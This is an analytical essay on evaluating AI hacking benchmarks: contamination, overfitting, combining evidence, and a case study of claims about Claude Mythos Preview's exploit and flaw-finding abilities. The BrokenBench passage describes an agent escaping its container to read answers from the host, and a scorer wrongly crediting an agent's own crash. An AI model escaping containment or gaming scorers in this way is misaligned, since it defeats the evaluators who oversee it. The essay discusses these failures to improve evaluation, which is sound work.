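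Models trained before either set of tasks existed make a safer panel, but task difficulty may differ between older and newer models, and between model families. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares difficulty estimates for a general-knowledge test from 99 early models and 606 recent ones. The correlation was 0.83, whereas noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97. Between 30 and 45 percent of the questions also behaved differently for particular families of models, even after the researchers matched the models by overall ability.

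Old models may also be too weak to measure a task's difficulty. If no model on the panel can solve it, we can tell that it is hard but not how hard. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply a similar formula to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and they think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones for this reason. In a contamination test, overestimating the difficulty of the new tasks would hide memorization, because we would expect a model to do worse on them even if it had not memorized the old ones.

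Even a clear anomaly can have more than one possible cause. Land and Bikel found that one model matched 78 percent of the answer-key entries they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38 percent for similar models. The keys could have been in its training data, or its developers could have tuned it to the benchmark. Land and Bikel say we can't tell which from the responses alone.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

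A tester can use Bayes' rule to combine results from different tests. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of seeing the result if that explanation were true, and rescale the products so they add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a model has a very high public score. The tester initially puts the chance that skill is the main explanation at 50 percent, with 25 percent each for contamination and overfitting, and then runs three tests. All the numbers here are invented.

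| Result | Chance if skill | Chance if contamination | Chance if overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls sharply on new tasks | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Transcript audit finds real attacks and no recited flags | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Score holds up on a private suite | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The first figure isn't zero because a skilled model could still do much worse on new tasks if they happened to be harder. After the fall on new tasks, the products are 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 for skill, 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for contamination and 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 for overfitting. Dividing each by their total of 0.40 gives the second row of the next table. The tester repeats the process for each further result.

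| | Skill | Contamination | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| After the fall on new tasks | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| After the clean audit | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| After the good private score | 73% | 9% | 18% |

The audit is evidence against contamination, but it can't separate skill from overfitting, because an overfitted agent also carries out real attacks. The private suite is the test that separates those two. If the score had collapsed on the private suite, the final probabilities would have been 14 percent for skill, 29 percent for contamination and 57 percent for overfitting.

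The audit figure for contamination is the easiest to dispute. An agent that remembers a method will attack the target normally, and its transcript may look clean. If the chance of a clean audit under contamination were 70 percent instead of 20, the final probability of skill would be 59 percent and that of contamination 26. Testers can estimate such figures by auditing runs in which they know the model has seen the solutions. (The example also treats the explanations as alternatives, although a real score may contain some of each.)

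### Tests that share a flaw

Multiplying the chances like this is valid only if, under each explanation, one result doesn't make another more likely. That often isn't true. For example, scores could fall on both new tasks and altered tasks because both sets are harder than the original. If the tester hasn't calibrated the difficulty of either set, the two falls aren't independent signs of contamination.

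The error can be large. Suppose a skilled model has an 80 percent chance of doing well on a private suite and an unskilled one has a 20 percent chance. One good result favors skill by 4 to 1, and two independent ones favor it by 16 to 1. Now suppose both suites use the same scoring program, and most of the unskilled model's 20 percent comes from a 15 percent chance that the program has a loophole. If the loophole exists, the unskilled model does well on both suites, so the chance of two good results is about 15 percent instead of 4. The two together favor skill by only

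(0.80 × 0.80) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 4 to 1

The second suite adds almost no evidence. Starting from even odds, a tester who counted both suites as independent evidence would be 94 percent sure of the model's skill, when only about 80 percent was justified. A new suite built by different people, with a different scorer, would add much more than a third suite of the same kind.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks, Rieck and Sadeghi) describes three sources of error that running more tasks may not remove. It illustrates them with an invented benchmark, BrokenBench, in which agents try to find flaws in programs running in containers.

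One problem is that the benchmark itself has vulnerabilities. An agent might escape its container, read the answers for every task on the host computer, and get a perfect score without examining any programs. They conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the targets, and that testers shouldn't rely on the agent to follow the rules. They suggest hiding canary strings where an honest solver has no reason to look, and rejecting the score if one appears in the agent's output. They also suggest telling an agent to cheat and checking whether it succeeds within a budget of, say, $10,000. The threshold is arbitrary and would need to rise as models improve, but the experiment could expose a shared loophole that ordinary runs had missed.

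Benchmarks also go stale. Abdelnabi et al. compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They suggest keeping some tasks fixed for comparisons over time, which would provide the common tasks that an item response model needs.

The last source is uncertainty that arises while the agent runs. In one BrokenBench example, the agent writes a testing program that has its own memory bug. When the program crashes, the scorer credits the agent with finding a flaw in the target. Agents also take different paths on different runs, so the researchers want evaluators to report the variance and the worst result as well as the average. The worst result matters most for an agent that defends a system.

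The paper reports no new experiments, so it can't show how often these problems change a published score. But it gives a useful list of things to check before treating two benchmarks as independent.

### What evaluators should publish

Official guidance is still taking shape. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes draft US practices for designing, running and reporting benchmark tests, which would be voluntary. For a hacking score, readers need at least the following:

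- The exact version of the model and its knowledge cutoff, with the date when each task or flaw became public.
- The scaffold and the limits on tokens, turns and time, along with what the runs actually cost, including failures.
- The number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the rule that turns attempts into a score (such as pass@k), with a 95 percent interval that treats tasks as the unit.
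- What the agent could reach on the internet, and what its instructions said about looking up solutions.
- How many transcripts the evaluator audited, how, and what the score was before and after removing unsupported successes.
- Results for at least one comparison model on the same tasks under the same conditions.

The audit results matter even to readers who only want to know which model is best, because an audit can change the ranking. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by a demonstrated attack, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall and about zero on tasks from Hack The Box.

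Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues come close to this standard for their public tasks. They released all 4,400 attempts, with the result, token count and cost of each, and a script that recalculates the scores. An evaluator with private tasks could publish the same figures for each attempt, with a code number in place of the task's name. Readers could then calculate the intervals and paired comparisons themselves without learning what the tasks are.

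## A worked case: the jump reported for Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Over the next two months, security specialists argued whether the model was a real leap or mostly a marketing success. Both sides had evidence, but much of it lacked the budgets and attempt counts readers needed to judge it.

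### What Anthropic claimed

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that the model was much better both at finding flaws and at turning them into exploits.

To find flaws, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to look for a vulnerability. Each agent started from a different file. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. Across all their targets, they said they had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. More than 99 percent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so outsiders couldn't check most of them.

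The best-known evidence on exploits came from tests on the JavaScript engine in Firefox 147. Claude Opus 4.6 built working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

That comparison is less dramatic than it looks. Anthropic's system card for the model describes 250 trials, each starting from one of 50 groups of crashes. But the model could use any of the crashes, and almost every successful run ended up exploiting the same two flaws. The trials were therefore closer to 250 attempts at one problem than to 250 separate problems. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In total it could exploit four different flaws, and Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. Four against one is still a clear improvement, but it is a long way from 181 against 2. (The test also left out the browser's sandbox.)

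### The skeptics

Early critics mostly objected to how little Anthropic had disclosed. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a friend in cybersecurity who didn't doubt some of the results but couldn't tell under what conditions the model had found the flaws or how much humans had helped.

Other critics thought AI had already been good at finding bugs for some time. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a vulnerability researcher with early access who said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The researcher agreed that Mythos Preview was an improvement, because it found more with simpler instructions. Stanislav Fort's company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognize some of the flaws Anthropic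 had showcased. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, called the hype "primarily marketing" after the model found one minor flaw in his code.

A third argument was that OpenAI had caught up. GPT-5.5 came out a few weeks later and scored about the same as Mythos on several tests. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing.

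These arguments are about different things. AISLE and curl bear on finding flaws, whereas most of the tests on which GPT-5.5 did well measure exploitation. The third argument is also compatible with a large jump, since two companies could have made one at about the same time. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, points out that this would be more worrying, because it would mean that the ability was spreading quickly. (He also withdrew his own earlier statement that the model could break into almost any computer on Earth.)

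### Epoch AI's index

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index called the Cyber-ECI. The benchmarks include CTF tasks, cyber ranges and exploit-building tests, and only one focuses on defense. Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the trend since early 2025 and measured how far each new model was above it.

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90 percent interval |
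|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

On the old trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview was due around November 2026. Even the low end of its interval is three months ahead of the trend, so the jump probably isn't noise. The evidence that it beat GPT-5.5 is weaker, because their intervals overlap. But both estimates use the same trend line and so share some of their error, which means the overlap makes the lead look less certain than it is.

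Epoch AI also allowed for tasks that no model can solve. It assumed that the highest possible score on ExploitGym was 65 percent. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, or 17 percent, which is about 27 percent of that maximum. Epoch AI found that the results didn't depend much on the exact ceiling, as long as it was at least 50 percent.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and the smart contract test SCONE-bench. Anthropic ran its own models on all of these except AISI's ranges, although Cheng and colleagues say that ExploitBench's developers received the transcripts and verified the results. Most of the benchmarks also use public flaws or puzzles, and combining fifteen scores does not remove contamination that the benchmarks share.

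### Two versions and a low ceiling

Part of the confusion about GPT-5.5 arose because Mythos Preview had two versions. Some testers had an early checkpoint, while the organizations in Project Glasswing got a stronger one in April. Epoch AI found that the early version really was close to GPT-5.5.

The table combines AISI's results with the figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

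| AISI test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview (early) | Mythos Preview (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert CTF tasks | 71.4% | 68.6% | – |
| The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same on the expert tasks. AISI ran each task five times, and its published percentages are consistent with 21 tasks, or 105 attempts per model. In that case, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72. AISI's first report had given Mythos Preview 73 percent, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

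The range results favor the April version, but ten attempts is a small sample. If the early and April versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the April version's favor about 18 percent of the time on The Last Ones alone, and about 3 percent of the time on both ranges combined. GPT-5.5's later results match the early version's, so the same percentages apply to them. The April version was therefore probably better than both the early version and GPT-5.5, at least on these two networks.

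Cybench was also too saturated to show the difference. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the tasks that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. On a test that easy, two strong models get similar scores even if one is better. The gap showed on harder tests such as ExploitBench.

### How much was memory?

The system card describes careful checks for memorization on other tests, but not on the hacking tests. For the SWE-bench coding tests, an automated auditor compared each of the model's patches with the official one and estimated the chance that the model had memorized it. At the card's reference setting, removing the suspicious problems narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. For a chart-reading test, Anthropic rewrote 100 questions so that the answers changed, and Mythos Preview scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro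 results because it couldn't estimate the effect of contamination.

The card describes no such check for Cybench, CyberGym or the Firefox test. The first two use public tasks and flaws, so the perfect score on Cybench and the 83 percent on CyberGym are weak evidence of new skill. Memorization matters less in the Firefox test because the model received the crashes anyway and still had to build the exploit.

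Carlini and colleagues admit that Mythos Preview sometimes relied on memory when they asked it to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel. In a few cases, it referred to published walkthroughs. This was one reason they turned to zero-days.

Other evidence suggests memory explains only a small part of the improvement in exploits. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contract exploits reported after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, and Mythos Preview reproduced each one within eight attempts. It stole a simulated $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next model, but one or two valuable contracts could account for most of that gap. For a V8 flaw from 2023, it built a far more reliable exploit than the public ones. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, had privately discussed the same approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they dismissed it as too complicated.

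Contamination alone seems unlikely to explain why the scores rose so suddenly. Many of the flaws in ExploitBench had been public for years, so Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had probably seen the same material as Mythos Preview. A stronger model might remember more of it, but Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws across all its runs, while no other model in the comparison fully exploited more than 2.

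Leakage during the tests is also a poor explanation for the jump. Carlini and colleagues kept their zero-day searches offline. ExploitBench used fresh secrets and also scanned its transcripts for cheating.

### Results on private tests

Mythos Preview mostly kept its lead on tests Anthropic couldn't train on, which suggests that the lead didn't come merely from tuning the model to public benchmarks. On AISI's expert tasks, even the early version scored 16 points above GPT-5.4 and 20 above Claude Opus 4.7. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private test of multi-stage attacks, Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 percent, according to Epoch AI's data.

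XBOW, which builds hacking agents, tested the model with a team of ten experts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 on XBOW's own benchmark. It was the only model to succeed on a test involving V8's sandbox.

XBOW's chart shows odds instead of percentages, which makes Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 look larger than it was. Mythos Preview found about 11 vulnerabilities for each one it missed, and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5. Those figures correspond to success rates of 92 and 88 percent.

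One private test showed a limit on the model's ability. An outside tester cited in the system card put an early version in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, and the model found no new way out. This isn't a sign of overfitting, because a model that had only learned the quirks of public benchmarks wouldn't have done so well on so many other private tests.

### More vulnerabilities, but also more money

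The most striking evidence for better flaw-finding is Epoch AI's count of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 organizations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May.

At the same time, Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. The new model's release therefore coincided with a large increase in spending. The counts also depend on when organizations publish flaws, so some of the April total may come from work done with earlier models.

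An invented example shows why the count can't separate the two causes. Suppose an organization could search its code with either of two models, on either of two budgets, and would find this many serious flaws:

| | $10,000 budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8 | 20 |
| New model | 12 | 30 |

An organization that moves from the old model on a small budget to the new model on a large one finds 30 flaws instead of 8, which is 3.75 times as many. The better model accounts for a factor of only 1.5, and the larger budget for a factor of 2.5. But if the old model had found 10 flaws on the large budget, the same rise would be mostly due to the model. The Glasswing data include only the equivalents of the 8 and the 30, so they can't show how much of the rise is due to the model.

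Firefox offers a slightly better comparison, because Mozilla was already using AI before Mythos Preview arrived. Wiblin roughly estimates that Firefox had about 25 security fixes a month in 2025. That rose to about 65 in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with a purpose-built scaffold. In April, the same approach with Mythos Preview contributed about 271. A fourfold increase after changing the model suggests that the model mattered. But Wiblin doesn't say how much compute Mozilla used in each period, and the people running the system were also getting better at using it.

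Statements from Glasswing partners have the same problem. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing around the project, said that some partners had found twice as many serious flaws in a few weeks as they normally would in a year. That shows the searches were productive, but not how an older model would have done with the same resources. Epoch AI also cautions that the partners received free credits and so weren't neutral.

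Anthropic's estimate of thousands of serious flaws depends on a small sample of 198 reports. The company's contractors reviewed these reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. The estimate assumes that the other reports are just as accurate and that the maintainers would agree with the contractors.

### What AISLE showed

All eight small models in AISLE's test spotted a known FreeBSD flaw, but most of those retested also flagged the repaired code as vulnerable. The older OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models worked out the full chain of errors, and one that had correctly assessed the FreeBSD flaw called the OpenBSD code robust.

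*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE told the models where to look and gave them hints. Fort had already acknowledged much of this, writing that the tests didn't show open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own. He argues that a good system can narrow the search first, and that many cheap models searching everywhere could beat one brilliant model.

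That plan depends on the false alarm rate. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed. A model that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 20 percent of the safe functions would produce 2,008 reports, of which 1,998 would be wrong. A person or a better system would have to sort through all the reports.

AISLE's later evidence is stronger because it involves new flaws in real software. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, reports that his company was credited with finding five flaws fixed in OpenSSL's April 2026 security release. Anthropic was also credited with one of the five, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. By Fort's count, each company was also credited with finding three flaws in FreeBSD. Fort doesn't claim to match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

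These credits show that other models can find serious flaws in heavily tested software when experts build a good system around them, but not that those models are as good as Mythos Preview. Fort doesn't say how much either company spent, and AISLE had been searching such projects since mid-2025. Anthropic also had many findings that weren't yet public. Fort and Anthropic each have a commercial interest in the comparisons they make.

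### The curl scan

curl is a hard test because so many people and tools had already searched its code. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says that AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Someone with access to Mythos Preview then scanned about 178,000 lines of code for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team decided that one was real but minor, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

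Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than the earlier tools. But those tools had searched first, when there were more flaws to find and they were easier to spot, so he couldn't compare them directly. Epoch AI suggested that the earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could otherwise have found.

Later disclosures show that curl still had many vulnerabilities to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18, four of them of medium severity and one dating from 2001. The Mythos Preview scan had found one of the 18, if its flaw was fixed in that release as Stenberg had planned. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced another 22 in October, including a rare high-severity one.

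Some of these flaws may have entered the code after the scan, but the one from 2001 was certainly there, so a lack of flaws can't explain the scan's poor result. The scan may have been too short, or the model may have been weak at finding flaws of this kind. It's hard to tell which, because Stenberg doesn't say how much computation the scan used. A single scan with an unknown amount of computation is weak evidence about the model's limits, although it does count against the idea that Mythos Preview finds almost everything.

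In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says his team confirmed five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. His team had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, and he doesn't know which model the service uses. Still, the low confirmation rate is a good reason not to count a model's reports as vulnerabilities before the maintainers have judged them.

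### The experiment that would separate model from money

To find out how much the model itself contributed, a tester could give old and new models the same code and the same budget. For example, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and a cheap open-weight model could each search the same versions of 50 programs. Those versions should be newer than every model's knowledge cutoff, and AI tools should not have searched the programs before.

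The tester would need to compare the models at more than one budget, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones do. A comparison at $100 per program might therefore have a different winner from one at $10,000. The tester should also count the cost of checking reports, since a cheap model with many false alarms could be expensive to use.

The maintainers would receive the models' reports mixed together, in a standard format and without model names. Otherwise, a maintainer who had read about Mythos Preview might take its reports more seriously, or be harder on them. The maintainers would decide which flaws were real and how severe they were, and the tester would count each flaw once per model. Each model should run in a common scaffold and also in the best one available for it, so the result doesn't depend on a scaffold that suits only one model.

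Two published tests come close. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the crashes automatically. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest severity levels, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6. It also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

That suggests a real improvement in finding flaws as well as exploiting them. But the same number of runs can cost more with one model than another. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. If both models used the same number of tokens, one Mythos Preview run would then cost as much as five Opus 4.6 runs. Some of the extra Opus runs would find the same crashes again, so it's unclear whether they would be enough to match Mythos Preview's results.

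XBOW found Mythos Preview exceptionally precise for the number of tokens it used, but not the best on XBOW's benchmarks after adjusting for estimated running costs. Giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. However, XBOW relied on its own benchmarks and did not have maintainers review new flaws blind.

In June, Epoch AI still considered it unclear how much Claude Mythos Preview had improved at finding flaws on a fixed budget. None of the later curl results, up to November 2026, came from an equal-budget comparison with blind judging, so they don't resolve the question.

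### Verdicts on the two claims

The table gives the most likely contribution of each explanation to the jump that Anthropic reported.

| Explanation | Finding flaws | Building exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | Probably some of it, but the size is unclear | Most of it |
| Contamination | None for true zero-days, beyond knowledge of similar flaws | Probably a small part |
| Overfitting | Little or none | Little |
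| More computation | Possibly most of the rise in vulnerability counts | A small part |

Anthropic's claim about exploits is well supported. Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier Claude models on several tests with equal time or turn limits, and its greater cost on ExploitBench doesn't explain its lead there. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is less consistent. It was very large on ExploitBench but only 157 successes to 120 on ExploitGym, and GPT-5.5 did about as well as the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's tests.

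The claimed leap in finding flaws is still unproven. Mythos Preview was clearly good at finding them, but so were earlier models, and Carlini and colleagues themselves say Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Epoch AI thinks the new model's main advantage may have been fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, also told Insurance Journal that the model helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. This could be because Mythos Preview is good at building exploits, which it can use to confirm the flaws it suspects.
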